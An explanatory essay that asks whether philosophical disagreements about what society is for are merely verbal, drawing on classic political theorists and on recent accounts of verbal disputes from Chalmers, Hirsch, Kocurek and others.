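# Is the Debate over the Ends of Society Merely Verbal?

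## What it means to ask what society is for

The ends of society are what a society, or its political order, is for. Philosophers have argued about them since ancient Greece. Their answers include living well, happiness, peace and the protection of property, and some hold that a free society has no single end. Some of these answers conflict, while others only seem to because philosophers use a word in different senses or are answering different questions. The wording alone rarely shows whether a conflict is real.

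Suppose a town council has money for either street lighting or a swimming pool. One member, who wants the lights, says that society exists to keep people safe. Her colleague says she is wrong, because society exists so that people can live well. These statements don't settle whether the two disagree about what society is for. They may well disagree, but she may count a pleasant evening walk as part of being safe. She may be explaining why people first gathered in towns, while he is describing what a town should try to achieve now. Or they may want the same sort of town and differ only over whether lights or a pool would do more to bring it about.

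### The main answers

In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle begins by claiming that every community aims at some good, and that the political community, which includes all the others, aims at the highest. He says the state exists "for the sake of a good life". He denies that security or trade could be its purpose, since any two cities with a commercial treaty would then be one state.

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), takes the purpose of society to be peace. He argues that people accept the restraints of a commonwealth to escape the war that breaks out when no visible power keeps them in awe. They authorise a sovereign, one person or an assembly, to use their combined strength for "their peace and common defence".

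John Locke argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the "great and chief end" for which people unite under government is the preservation of their property. Without government they have no settled law or impartial judge, and often nobody strong enough to enforce a just sentence, so their property is insecure.

Jeremy Bentham, in *The Greatest Happiness of the Greatest Number* (1830), calls the greatest happiness of all members of a society the "right and proper end" of government. When one person's happiness conflicts with another's, as it usually does, he accepts the greatest happiness of the greatest number instead.

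Two twentieth-century writers reject the search for a single end. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, the economist F. A. Hayek (1968) distinguishes a *taxis*, an order that somebody arranged for a purpose, from a *cosmos*, an order that formed without a designer. For Hayek, an open society is a *cosmos*. It has no purpose of its own, but its members use it for many purposes, some of which conflict. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott held a related view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott*, he thought the key distinction in modern politics concerns the character and purpose of the state. In what he called civil association, people are joined by "the acknowledgement of the authority" of laws (quoted in Liberty Matters 2024). Contemporary Thinkers' *On Human Conduct*, a summary of Oakeshott's main book on the subject, contrasts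 this with enterprise association, which people form to pursue a common purpose.

### Four senses of "end"

These writers use the word "end" in at least four ways, and sometimes one writer uses it in two. So the answers set out above may only look like rivals.

An end can be the reason why people form societies. Hobbes uses "final cause, end, or design of men" for their motive in putting themselves under restraint, which is the prospect of their own preservation and a more contented life. Locke likewise writes about the end of men's *uniting*. Aristotle separates origin from purpose, since he thinks the city arises from bare need and continues for the good life.

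An end can also be what justifies coercion, and therefore what limits it. Locke argues that no rational creature changes its condition with the intention of being worse off. So people who gave up their natural freedom to protect themselves, their liberty and their property cannot have given the legislature any power that reaches beyond the common good. A reader can accept the premise about motives and still doubt the conclusion, because the residents of a town founded for its harbour may have good reason, two centuries later, to let it tax them for a hospital.

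An end can also be what people ought to aim at. Aristotle uses this sense when he writes that virtue must be the care of any state that deserves the name. Bentham explains frankly that when he says the greatest happiness ought to be the end of the law, he is reporting his own wish that the people in power take it for their end.

The remaining sense covers what a society in fact brings about. Bentham comes close to it with his "actual end" of government, which he thinks is everywhere the greatest happiness of those who hold power. Strictly, that is a claim about what rulers pursue, and he bases it on the history of all nations and the strength of self-interest in everyone. Hayek will not call an effect an end at all. He says that an order nobody designed "cannot properly be said to have a purpose", however useful people find it, and he traces the opposite idea, that order supposes an end,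 to a passage in Bentham. Part of this disagreement is plainly about a word. If we call the regular benefits of a thing its ends, then Hayek's open society has thousands of them, and he could cite no fact to the contrary. But agreeing on the word would not settle his further claim that attempts to make the market serve some ideal of distributive justice will reduce the total wealth in which everyone can share.

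### What "society" refers to

"Society" can mean the state, the community or the whole of humanity, and an answer plausible for one may be odd for another. In the passages above, Hobbes and Bentham are talking about political power. Hobbes's commonwealth exists only once people have authorised a sovereign, and the subject of Bentham's sentence is "government".

Aristotle's subject is wider. Where Benjamin Jowett's translation has "state", the Greek has *polis*, which means the city with its households, cults and friendships as well as its magistrates. Aristotle imagines Corinth and Megara moved together until their walls touch, and says that they would still not be one city, even if their citizens could intermarry. Ten thousand carpenters, farmers and shoemakers who shared nothing except trade and a defensive alliance would not be a state either. He also remarks that the word "state" is ambiguous,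 though he does not think the difficulty very serious. Modern readers should take it more seriously, because the claim that a *polis* exists for the good life need not mean that a government institution such as a tax office does.

Locke uses the word "society" in two senses within a single paragraph. Under the law of nature, he writes, all mankind "make up one society". People who join a commonwealth leave that society for a smaller, "particular politic society", which Locke thinks nobody would need if it were not for the viciousness of "degenerate men". He gives the preservation of property as the chief end of the smaller society only, and the chapter does not say what humanity as a whole is for.

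Even the word "community" can be understood in different ways. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham calls the community a "fictitious body" made up of its members and takes its interest to be the sum of theirs. He adds that the phrase "interest of the community" is so general that its meaning is often lost. Someone who thinks a community has a good beyond that sum can still agree with Bentham, in the same words, that government should serve the interest of the community.

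The two councillors could be in this position. If she is talking about the council, which can fine and tax people, and he is talking about the town, with its choirs and families, then it may be true both that the council exists to keep people safe and that the town exists so that they can live well.

### The squirrel

The standard example of a dispute that a distinction dissolves is William James's story of the squirrel in *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). On a camping trip in the mountains, James came back from a walk to find his companions arguing about an imagined squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man on the other side runs round the tree to see the squirrel, but it moves round just as fast and keeps the trunk between them, so he never sees it. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but does he go round the squirrel? The camp was evenly split, and each side wanted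 James's vote.

James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depended on what the party meant in practice by "going round". If it means being to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west of it, and then north again, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Most of the party thought that this settled the matter. One or two of the more heated called it a "shuffling evasion" and said that they meant plain honest English "round". Their complaint has some merit, since ordinary English may favour one of the two meanings. But then they were arguing about English, since they agreed on what the man and the squirrel did.

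In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls this perhaps the most famous verbal dispute in philosophy. It tends to disappear once the parties sort out the language, which he takes to be a central mark of such disputes.

A sentence is a string of words, and a proposition is what a speaker asserts by uttering that sentence on a particular occasion. Propositions are what can be true or false. The sentence "It is raining" expresses one proposition when said in Oslo and another when said in Lima, and one may be true while the other is false. Chalmers gives the example of "Michael Jordan is tall", which one person affirms with academics in mind and another denies with basketball players in mind. Two sentences can also express the same proposition, as when an English speaker and a German speaker under the same umbrella each say in their own language that it is raining.

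Two people contradict each other when one asserts a proposition and the other denies that same proposition. In James's camp, call the compass-point claim *p* and the front-and-back claim *q*. One side asserted *p*, the other side denied *q*, and since *p* is true and *q* is false, both sides were right. They seemed to contradict each other because the sentence was the same. (Philosophers who have tried to define verbal disputes disagree about whether every case fits this pattern.)

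However, a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal or substantive, depending on what the two speakers already agree on. Chalmers imagines people who agree that a man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. Their dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" is an ordinary factual one, which somebody could settle by looking. A dispute over "society exists to keep people safe" can likewise be of either kind.

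James drew a general test from the story. A dispute is idle if nobody can find any practical difference that depends on which side is right. The councillors' dispute passes easily, because the town will get either lamps or a pool. But that shows only that something is at stake between them, and it could be any of several things.

### Four sources of disagreement

People who seem to disagree about the ends of society may disagree about what words mean, which question they are answering, the facts about how to achieve those ends, or the ends themselves. Most real arguments involve more than one of these.

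More of the disagreement between the classic answers is verbal than their slogans suggest. Hobbes's answer is the safety of the people, but he uses "safety" to mean more than "a bare preservation". It includes all the other contentments of life that people can get by lawful work without harm to the commonwealth, which brings it closer to Aristotle's good life than the word suggests. Locke likewise uses "property" as a general name for "lives, liberties and estates", so a critic who says that he cares about landowners and forgets about freedom has misread his definition.

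People can agree on what every word means and still talk past each other because they are answering different questions. Bentham says that the proper end of government is the happiness of the greatest number, and that its actual end is the happiness of the rulers. These claims are consistent because the first is about what government ought to pursue and the second is about what it does pursue. But if two speakers each made one of the claims and left out "proper" and "actual", they could argue at length even though their claims are compatible.

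People who want the same thing from society can still disagree about which means will achieve it. Hobbes and Locke both want people to be secure in their lives and in what they have earned. Hobbes thinks that a sovereign who gives up the power to judge, raise money or make war at his own discretion lets the country slide back into civil war. Locke thinks that people are safe only under a ruler bound by standing laws and upright judges. Much of this disagreement is about what happens to countries with limited governments, and historians have as much to say about that as philosophers. But some of it is about ends, because Locke counts liberty itself among the things that government has to preserve. Knowledge of means can even be useful to people with opposite aims. Bentham tells readers who do not share his wish for the general happiness that they may still find his book useful, since they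 can study the arrangements he recommends and do the reverse.

Even if we grant Hobbes his broad sense of safety, he and Aristotle still disagree about ends. Hobbes denies that there is any "utmost aim" or "greatest good" of the sort the old moral philosophers described. He says that a person whose desires have come to an end can no more live than one whose senses have stopped. Aristotle thinks that there is a best kind of life, and that a state which does not care whether its citizens are good has become a mere alliance. They are not just using "good" in different senses, and it is hard to think of a fact about means that would lead them to agree. The councillors would be in the same position if they agreed on every definition and crime figure, but she still preferred a safe, dull town and he still preferred a livelier one where people sometimes got hurt.

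## When a dispute is only about words

In "Of Some Verbal Disputes", an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume complained that philosophers often argue about words while imagining that they are settling something very important. His example is the distinction between virtues and talents. Everybody admires courage, good sense and wit, and thinks less of people who lack them. Hume thought it mattered little whether we call wit a virtue or a talent, because English draws no exact line between the two words, and anyone who grants that we admire wit has already granted the interesting part. He wrote that the question had come to look serious because theologians treated morality like civil law, with rewards and punishments attached, and so had to care whether a quality was voluntary. That explanation slightly weakens his case, because it matters a good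 deal which qualities are virtues to someone who thinks that only virtues deserve a reward.

Hume did not define a verbal dispute. Without a definition, it is easy to accuse people of arguing only about words and hard to check whether the accusation is true. A critic could make it against Hobbes and Aristotle as easily as against James's campers. Recent philosophers have proposed several definitions, which classify easy cases the same way but differ on harder ones.

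### Five test cases

Chalmers makes James's squirrel case harder by supposing that both campers defer to their linguistic community, so each means by "go round" whatever English speakers in general mean by it. Since English speakers mean only one thing by the phrase, the campers mean the same thing, and one of them is mistaken about what it is.

He takes another case from *Moby-Dick*. Ishmael, the narrator, says that the whale is a fish, though he knows that the naturalist Linnaeus has pointed out its lungs and warm blood. The two men differ over whether "fish" should cover everything that looks and lives like a fish or only a scientific kind, and they can differ over this while agreeing on the facts about whales.

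In another example from Chalmers, Sue has said something false that she believed was true. Two people agree about this and about how much she was to blame. One says that she didn't lie. The other says that she did, because he wrongly thinks that any false statement is a lie, though he will change his mind when he reflects on the concept.

In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) quotes a case from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. The English word "billion" means 10⁹, while the German "Billion" means 10¹². Fozzy, an American, says that there are more than seven billion people on earth. Guido, a German who speaks English, replies that there are far fewer, although both know roughly how many people there are.

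None of these people seems to disagree about a squirrel, a whale, Sue's conduct or the population of the earth. A good definition should therefore count all five disputes as verbal, or give a reason for leaving one out.

### Definitions and propositions

One proposal, which Chalmers calls a common one, explains verbal disputes by differences in definition. On this proposal, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal if S is equivalent by definition to S1 for one party and to S2 for the other, and the parties agree on whether S1 is true and whether S2 is true. The squirrel dispute fits because one camper would define "going round" by compass points and the other by the squirrel's front and back, and everyone in the camp agrees on what the man did in both respects.

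The equivalence has to hold by definition. Suppose two people argue over whether a country is free, and they agree that it holds elections and censors its newspapers. He says it is free because he believes that all and only free countries happen to hold elections. She says it is not free because she believes that all and only free countries happen to leave the press alone. If a believed coincidence were enough, their dispute would be verbal, but they disagree about which sign of freedom to trust.

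The whale dispute is a counterexample to this proposal, because Ishmael and Linnaeus can disagree without either having a definition of "fish". Most people couldn't define most of the words they argue with, including "society" and "good". Chalmers therefore accepts the proposal as a sufficient condition for a verbal dispute but not a necessary one. An early version by the philosopher Eli Hirsch also fails for the dispute over "lie". Hirsch required that the parties would not retract their views on reflection, but Sue's accuser would.

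A sentence can express different propositions for two people even when nobody can define its terms. So another common proposal is that a dispute over a sentence S is verbal if and only if S expresses a proposition p for one party and a different proposition q for the other, one party asserts p while the other denies q, and both accept p and not-q. The dispute between Ishmael and Linnaeus meets these conditions as long as each uses "fish" in his own sense.

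The deferring campers, Sue's accuser and Guido do not fit this account, all for the same reason. According to semantic externalism, what a person's words mean depends partly on things outside the person's head, such as how the rest of the community talks. Guido is speaking English and wants to use "billion" as English speakers do, so his sentence means that there are far fewer than 7 × 10⁹ people on earth, which is false and contradicts what Fozzy said. The deferring campers likewise assert and deny the same proposition, as do the two people arguing about Sue, who share the concept of lying even though one of them has misapplied it. Yet telling Guido what "billion" means would end the argument at once, without anyone consulting a census.

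Chalmers calls disputes that fit the definition by propositions *narrowly verbal*. He notes that for almost any of them there is a similar dispute that doesn't fit, in which the same speakers defer to their community about what their words mean. He thinks it would be silly to have a verbal dispute about the phrase "verbal dispute", and he focuses on the wider class, which he calls *broadly verbal*. Cohnitz objects that philosophers seldom argue by uttering one sentence and its negation, so the definition is hard to apply to a disagreement spread over two books.

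### Hirsch's imaginary communities

Hirsch later addressed the problem of deference by imagining each party in a community where everyone talks exactly as that party does. In Chalmers's paraphrase, their dispute is verbal if and only if, on the correct view of how to interpret a language, they would then agree that each speaks the truth in his or her own language. If everyone in Guido's community used "billion" as he does, it would mean 10¹² and he would be right. Ishmael would likewise speak truly in calling the whale a fish, and the same holds for the deferring campers.

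The test fails on "lie", because Sue's accuser isn't relying on his community. He is wrong because he hasn't thought enough about a concept he already has. People who shared his habits would also withdraw the accusation on reflection, so "lie" would mean the same in their community as in ours, and he would still be wrong.

The phrase "correct view of how to interpret a language" also raises a difficulty. Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, cites a 2009 version that requires each side to be able to interpret the other *plausibly* as speaking a language in which its sentences are true. Hirsch concedes that with strange enough assumptions an interpreter can make almost anything come out true. He relies on charity, the principle of preferring interpretations on which people are reasonably accurate, but leaves open that other constraints may matter. Sassarini (2025), in *Frege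 Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, notes a conflict with Ted Sider's view that the real divisions in nature help fix what words refer to. If Sider is right, "fish" might pick out a biological kind even on a ship of Ishmaels, and the whole crew would be wrong.

Charitable interpretation can mislead in the debate about ends. A generous reader could reconcile Hobbes with Aristotle by supposing that the "greatest good" Hobbes denies is something Aristotle never affirmed. That supposition might be correct, or it might only reflect the reader's wish to be charitable.

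### Disagreement about meaning

On Chalmers's own definition, a dispute over S is broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S, and the dispute over S arises wholly because of that disagreement. All five cases fit this definition. Guido, for instance, believes that "billion" means a number a thousand times larger than it does, and this disagreement about the word is the only source of his dispute with Fozzy. If the disagreement about meaning explains only part of the dispute, the dispute is partly verbal.

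Most of the difficulty in Chalmers's definition lies in the words "in virtue of". People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer also disagree about whom the word "murderer" applies to, but their disagreement about the word follows from their disagreement about him. An argument about a word can also cause another argument without making it verbal, since two people might fall out over "billion" and then contradict each other about everything from spite. Chalmers wants the disagreement about the word to explain the dispute more directly. His rough check is whether the parties, if reasonable, would agree about S once they agreed on the meaning of T. The check can mislead, because two people who settle the meaning of a word might like each other better for it and then give way on a question of fact. In the end Chalmers relies on examples, and on a characteristic pointlessness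 that verbal disputes show when somebody asks what difference the answer makes.

Cohnitz objects first that the definition seems to require speakers to have beliefs, perhaps unspoken, about what their words mean. But children use words competently before they can make judgements about language, and presumably they can have verbal disputes. His second objection extends externalism from words to thoughts. If the meaning of Guido's words depends on his community, perhaps the content of his thoughts does too. If asked, Guido and Fozzy will both say that "seven billion" means seven billion. Chalmers wants a richer notion of meaning on which such empty agreement doesn't count. Cohnitz replies that this requires an account of what Guido has in mind that doesn't depend on how other people talk. He would locate the difference between Guido and Fozzy in the meaning each privately attaches to the word.

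### What speakers intend

The philosopher Vermeulen's 2018 definition of a verbal dispute starts from speaker's meaning, which is what a person intends to convey, whether or not the words are right for it. As Sassarini quotes it, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal when two conditions hold. First, the parties use S with different speaker's meanings, so that what one means by asserting S does not conflict with what the other means by denying it. Second, each party wrongly thinks the other is denying what he or she meant.

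Guido means that there are far fewer than 7 × 10¹² people, and Fozzy would agree, but Fozzy thinks Guido is denying the ordinary figure. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (Knoll 2021) relies on the same notion in a variant of the case. Anna, who is German, remembers from school that English "billion" does not mean the same as German "Billion". She overcorrects by using the English word to mean a million, and says that one billion is 10⁶. Ben contradicts her, but neither of them is wrong about any number.

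The squirrel dispute fits Vermeulen's definition in both versions, and so does the dispute over "lie" if we describe Sue's accuser as intending to convey only that what she said was false. The whale is a harder case, because that dispute isn't verbal on this definition. Ishmael and Linnaeus can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about "fish". Ishmael himself lists the lungs and warm blood, so he knows what Linnaeus means, and he doesn't take Linnaeus to be denying that whales swim and have fins.

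Cohnitz and Kocurek differ on what a verbal dispute is. Cohnitz holds that people cannot knowingly talk past one another. Kocurek thinks that people who know exactly what the other means can still have a verbal disagreement, and he gives the example of Pluto. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" to exclude bodies that, like Pluto, have not cleared their orbital neighbourhood. Nadia follows the new definition. Yahya knows it too, and agrees with her about Pluto's size and orbit, but says that Pluto is still a planet to him.

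Sassarini doubts that speaker's meaning avoids the problems of externalism, as Vermeulen hoped it would. In one of Vermeulen's examples, a woman says that there is a hippopotamus in the fridge, intending to convey that it contains an orange. Asked what she intends to convey, she may well answer "that there is a hippopotamus in the fridge". If community usage fixes the content of her beliefs, it also fixes the content of her intentions.

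### Plans for using words

Kocurek's own account starts from *semantic plans*, which are intentions to attach certain meanings to certain expressions. A plan can be incomplete, as when someone hasn't decided whether to call a burrito a sandwich. It can also be conditional, as when someone plans to use "planet" however astronomers do without knowing how they use it. Yahya and Nadia have no false beliefs about Pluto or English, but they have different semantic plans.

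In its simple form the account uses sets of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Let B1 be the set of worlds that fit the beliefs of the person who accepts S, and B2 the set that fit the beliefs of the person who rejects it. Let P1 and P2 be the sets of worlds in which S is true as each of them interprets it. To accept S is for B1 to lie wholly inside P1, and to reject S is for B2 to share no world with P2. Their disagreement is then:

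- wholly verbal if B1 does not lie wholly inside P2 and B2 shares some world with P1;
- wholly factual if B1 lies wholly inside P2 and B2 shares no world with P1;
- partly verbal in every other case.

To judge how far a dispute is verbal, we ask whether the two sides would still disagree if either adopted the other's interpretation. Suppose one councillor says the town is safe, meaning that it has little crime. His colleague says it isn't, because for her a safe town must also be one where people enjoy an evening walk. If both believe that crime is low and that nobody goes out after dark, their disagreement is wholly verbal. If they agree that crime is low, but he thinks the streets are full of people strolling and she thinks they are empty, it is partly verbal, because they would still disagree if he adopted her meaning but not if she adopted his. If he thinks crime is low and the streets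 are full, while she thinks crime is high and the streets are empty, it is wholly factual, even though they mean different things by "safe".

For speakers who defer, Kocurek offers two versions of the account and doesn't choose between them. The interpretation-first version looks at the meaning each speaker ends up with, so Guido's dispute is verbal. On the plan-first version it is factual, because he and Fozzy both plan to use "billion" as English speakers do and disagree only about how English speakers use it. The same holds for the dispute over "lie" if Sue's accuser means to use the word in its ordinary sense. The plan-first verdict has some appeal, because Guido, unlike Yahya, is objectively wrong about English.

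The table shows which disputes are verbal on each definition. For the definition by equivalence, the entries are based on the definitions the parties would give.

| Definition | Squirrel | Deferring squirrel | Whale | "Lie" | "Billion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent by definition | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Distinct propositions | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Hirsch's communities | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
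| Chalmers: disagreement about meaning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Vermeulen: speaker's meaning | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kocurek: interpretation first | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kocurek: plan first | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The definition by distinct propositions and the plan-first account agree in every column, as do Chalmers and the interpretation-first account. Anyone who calls a dispute about ends verbal should say which of these groups of cases they mean. A dictionary will help two people who misunderstand what most English speakers mean by "liberty", but not two people who have knowingly adopted different senses of the word.

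### Why verbalness belongs to a pair of people

On all of these definitions, whether a dispute is verbal or substantive depends on what the two people in it mean and believe. In Knoll's example, Ada says that the pope is a bachelor and Bertie says that he isn't. Suppose both know that he is unmarried and that his office forbids him to marry, but Ada uses "bachelor" for any unmarried man, while Bertie uses it only for unmarried men who are free to marry. Their dispute is then merely verbal. If instead both use "bachelor" for any unmarried man, and Bertie believes that the pope has a wife, their dispute is substantive, even though they say the same words as before.

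The same holds for the sentence "Free will is compatible with determinism", where determinism is the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson may disagree substantively about it, because they disagree about whether people are morally responsible for what they do in a determined world. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about responsibility and differ only over how much responsibility the term "free will" requires. So a philosopher can have a verbal dispute over this sentence with one opponent and a substantive dispute with another.

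On Sider's test, as Knoll explains it, a yes-or-no question is itself defective if some word in it has several candidate meanings that fit our usage and match the divisions in nature equally well, and the answer depends on which of them we choose. "Is the pope a bachelor?" is defective in this way, but "Was Kant a bachelor?" isn't, since Kant counts as a bachelor on every candidate meaning. Knoll drops the part about nature, which many philosophers reject, and argues that the defect is logically independent of verbal disputes. Anna and Ben have a merely verbal dispute even though number words are as precise as words get. Ada and Bertie have a real dispute about whether the pope is a bachelor if Bertie thinks he is married, even though "bachelor" is loose. But Knoll accepts that a loose word is weak evidence of a verbal dispute, because people can use it in several equally good ways. "Freedom"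 and "the common good" are very loose, which is a reason to suspect that disputes about them are verbal, but doesn't prove that any particular one is.

Knoll describes Ada and Bertie, when they talk past each other, as speaking about "subtly different topics". In her view, a topic depends heavily on the disputants' detailed interests and intentions. She imagines Hannah, on holiday in Rome, asking George whether the pope is a bachelor when all she wants to know is whether he is unmarried. George could correctly reply that her question has no clear answer, but this would be unhelpful, because the question she cares about does have one. Kocurek worries about defining verbal disputes by topic. If we define topics broadly enough, nobody ever talks past anybody, since Yahya and Nadia are both talking about whether Pluto is a planet. Tying topics to what speakers want to find out partly answers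 this worry, but only where they know what they want to find out, and people who argue about what society is for may not.

### Does anyone mean exactly the same thing?

If two people really disagree only when one accepts a proposition that the other rejects, there may be very little real disagreement. The philosopher Abreu Zavaleta has made this into a puzzle. Suppose Anna says that Carla is tall, and Bob, who last saw Carla when she was ten, says she isn't. Anna takes "tall" to mean at least 1.80 metres, and Bob takes it to mean at least 1.81. There are countless such thresholds, none better than its neighbours, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if two people picked the same one. Anna and Bob therefore attach different propositions to the sentence, which would make their dispute merely verbal. Nearly every word has some such margin, so nearly every dispute would be merely verbal. That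 can't be right, because when Bob sees a photograph of Carla, now two metres tall, he concedes, and he has learned something about her.

Requiring only that the two beliefs cannot both be true doesn't help much. If Anna's threshold is 1.80 metres and Bob's is 1.60, her assertion conflicts with his denial. If we swap the thresholds, both can be true of a woman of 1.70 metres, and the dispute becomes verbal by accident. Kocurek reports Abreu Zavaleta's own answer, that a dispute is not merely verbal if some actual fact makes true, or makes false, what both speakers express. For example, Carla's height makes her tall by both Anna's standard and Bob's.

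Kocurek's simple account leads to the same verdict. Anna thinks Carla is about two metres tall, so she would accept the sentence at either threshold. Bob thinks Carla is the size of a child, so he would reject it at either. Their disagreement is therefore wholly factual, even though their thresholds differ by a centimetre.

In debates over the ends of society, no two people mean precisely the same thing by "living well". This difference makes a dispute verbal only if the case they are arguing about counts as living well in one person's sense but not in the other's. Someone who thinks that a famine-stricken country gives its people a good life has a substantive disagreement with nearly everybody, even if their definitions differ slightly.

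### Disagreement about what a thing is

On most of these definitions, people who disagree about whether whales are fish are differing over a word. Sassarini thinks that we should often describe such disputes differently. Perhaps the fisherman who calls whales fish and the biologist who denies it disagree about *what it is to be a fish*. The fisherman thinks that to be a fish is to be a vertebrate that lives in water, and the biologist thinks that it is to be a cold-blooded creature with gills. Two people could disagree about that without knowing the English word "fish". To settle their dispute, we would ask which properties matter most in classifying animals, for instance whether common descent counts for more than the capacity to interbreed, rather than look at how English speakers use the word.

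People who disagree about what a thing is usually disagree about the word as well. Sassarini points out that Newtonian and relativistic physicists give different accounts of what "mass" picks out, but nobody thinks they differ only about language, since their disagreement about the word comes from their disagreement about mass.

An obvious objection is that if being a fish is just being a vertebrate that lives in water, and both men agree that whales are vertebrates that live in water, then they have already agreed that whales are fish. Sassarini answers with a puzzle that the logician Gottlob Frege posed in 1892. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for the planet Venus, the first as seen in the evening and the second as seen in the morning. Jane may believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is bright, because she doesn't know that they are the same planet.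 Some philosophers conclude that the two sentences express different propositions. Others say that they express one proposition, but that whether we can truly say Jane believes it depends on how it is presented to her. On either view, people can agree that whales are aquatic vertebrates without yet agreeing that they are fish. Philosophers who reject both views must say that the two men agree completely, but they must also say that anyone who knows that Hesperus is Hesperus already believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus, even though it took astronomers a good deal of work to find that out. So complete agreement in this sense doesn't show that an argument is pointless.

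The two diagnoses can conflict even in ordinary cases. In *More than merely verbal disputes*, Miranda Vilchis (2021) distinguishes words, concepts and objects, and imagines two people who disagree over whether Gaius Octavius was the first Roman emperor because one of them knows him only as Caesar Augustus. He classes this dispute as merely verbal, since both have the same man in mind under different names. On Sassarini's approach, the person who says no may not know the historical fact that Octavius was Augustus.

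Her proposal is most convincing where some inquiry could show what the thing is, as in biology or physics. It is weaker for the squirrel, since it is hard to see what anyone could investigate to learn the true nature of going round. She agrees that some disputes are verbal, such as when a man in London and his friend on holiday in Italy argue on the phone about whether "this country" is too rainy, each wrongly thinking the other is in the same place. She also admits that she cannot tell whether her own belief about what fish are rests on a belief about the word "fish", or the other way round.

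The same uncertainty affects questions such as "What is freedom?" and "What is justice?". Chalmers thinks questions of this form are especially likely to cause verbal disputes. Suppose two people argue over whether a prosperous city under a kindly despot is free. If a survey of English usage would satisfy them, they were arguing about the word. If it would satisfy neither, they may be arguing about what freedom is, as Sassarini would say. But a survey wouldn't satisfy Yahya and Nadia either, since they already know how people use "planet". It would be more revealing to ask the two people arguing about the city what reasons they would accept for changing their minds, and whether those reasons concern the lives of the people there or only the convenience of having a word for them.

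## How two people can both be right and still argue

Both sides in James's camp were right because they meant different things by "going round". But two people can both be right and still argue even when they mean the same thing by every word they use. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, describes a group in a Dublin pub in 2016 discussing the American primary elections, in which the parties choose their candidates state by state. The table is too long for one conversation, so it splits into two. During a lull, everyone hears Aidan, at one end, say that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote. At the other end, Evan, an expert on the Sanders campaign, says it was 69.8%, and they start to argue. Aidan means the Alaska primary and Evan means the Hawaii primary, and both have the figure right.

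Both people know what "election" means, and they would agree on the result in each state if anyone named the states. They disagree only about which election they are discussing. An argument about the ends of society can start the same way, when one person is explaining why people live in societies and the other is saying what a society ought to do for its members.

### Answering different questions

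Miller points out that Vermeulen's definition doesn't cover the pub case, because it applies only when one person asserts a sentence and the other denies that same sentence. Brendan Balcerak Jackson, who came up with the "billion" case, looks instead at the question each person is trying to answer. On his definition, quoted in Koch's *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context* (2025), a merely verbal dispute resembles a genuine one in that the parties endorse contradictory sentences, but there is no question under discussion "to which the parties offer conflicting answers".

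The question under discussion is the question a speaker thinks the conversation is meant to answer at that moment, and two people in the same conversation can have different questions in mind. They argue at cross-purposes if they answer different questions but treat their answers as conflicting. Balcerak Jackson counts this as a merely verbal dispute, even when both people agree on what the words mean.

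He limits how broad the question may be. We can nearly always find some question that both people are addressing, such as how Sanders did in the primaries. But their answers to a question that broad don't conflict, since Sanders can have won 79.6% in one state and 69.8% in another. The relevant question is the immediate one, and here the two people are answering different ones.

Koch suggests a test for whether people are answering the same question. Two answers are *freely combinable* if someone who accepts one can coherently either accept or deny the other. Suppose one philosopher says that people have free will, meaning that they can deliberate and act on the result. Another says the same but means that people can act in ways that the laws of nature don't determine. Someone who believes in the first ability can coherently accept or deny the second, so the two philosophers are answering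 different questions.

Koch also objects to this account with an example. Two colleagues both say "let's meet bi-weekly", one meaning twice a week and the other every other week. They have misunderstood each other, yet they seem to be answering the same question, how often to meet. Their answers aren't freely combinable either, because nobody can sensibly think both arrangements best. To save the account we would have to divide questions very finely, and Koch thinks we could only decide where to divide them by looking at speaker's meaning, what each person intends to convey.

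This objection targets a version of the account that Koch adapted to cover agreement, and it is weaker against the original. Suppose both colleagues want to meet every other week, but one rejects "bi-weekly" because he takes it to mean "twice a week". They are answering the same question and their answers don't conflict, so Balcerak Jackson can still call the dispute merely verbal. But Koch is right that we can't tell which question people are answering from their words alone, because they can use the same sentence to answer different questions.

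### Real questions on both sides

Cohnitz writes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do would be to declare it over. That ends the argument but doesn't answer anyone's question. For example, a historian of the Sanders campaign would still want to know his share of the vote in both Alaska and Hawaii.

Balcerak Jackson thinks philosophers overlook this. For example, some critics say the debate over whether mental properties, such as being in pain, are identical to properties of the brain is merely verbal, and conclude that there is no substantive question to settle. He replies that even if the two sides are addressing subtly different questions, both questions may be substantive, and each side may have a substantive answer to its own. He suspects that critics confuse merely verbal disputes with other faults, such as when a sentence is impossible to dispute or has no determinate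 truth value. To show that a question is empty, a critic has to examine the question itself, not just show that two people misunderstood each other.

Philosophers of society make similar accusations. Jacques Maritain accused Charles De Koninck of changing the question about the common good, and G. A. Cohen argued that John Rawls had answered a question other than what justice is. Even if both accusations were correct, each dispute would leave two questions to answer where there had seemed to be one.

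### Common ground

Miller starts from the philosopher Carrie Jenkins's account, on which two people are having a merely verbal dispute when they don't disagree about its subject matter, and only seem to because they use some part of language differently. Miller complains that she gives no principled way to tell where one subject matter ends and another begins. For example, the Alaska and Hawaii primaries could be two subjects, or two parts of one subject, the primaries. Miller agrees with Vermeulen that Balcerak Jackson's account has a similar gap, because it doesn't explain what the parties to a conversation share.

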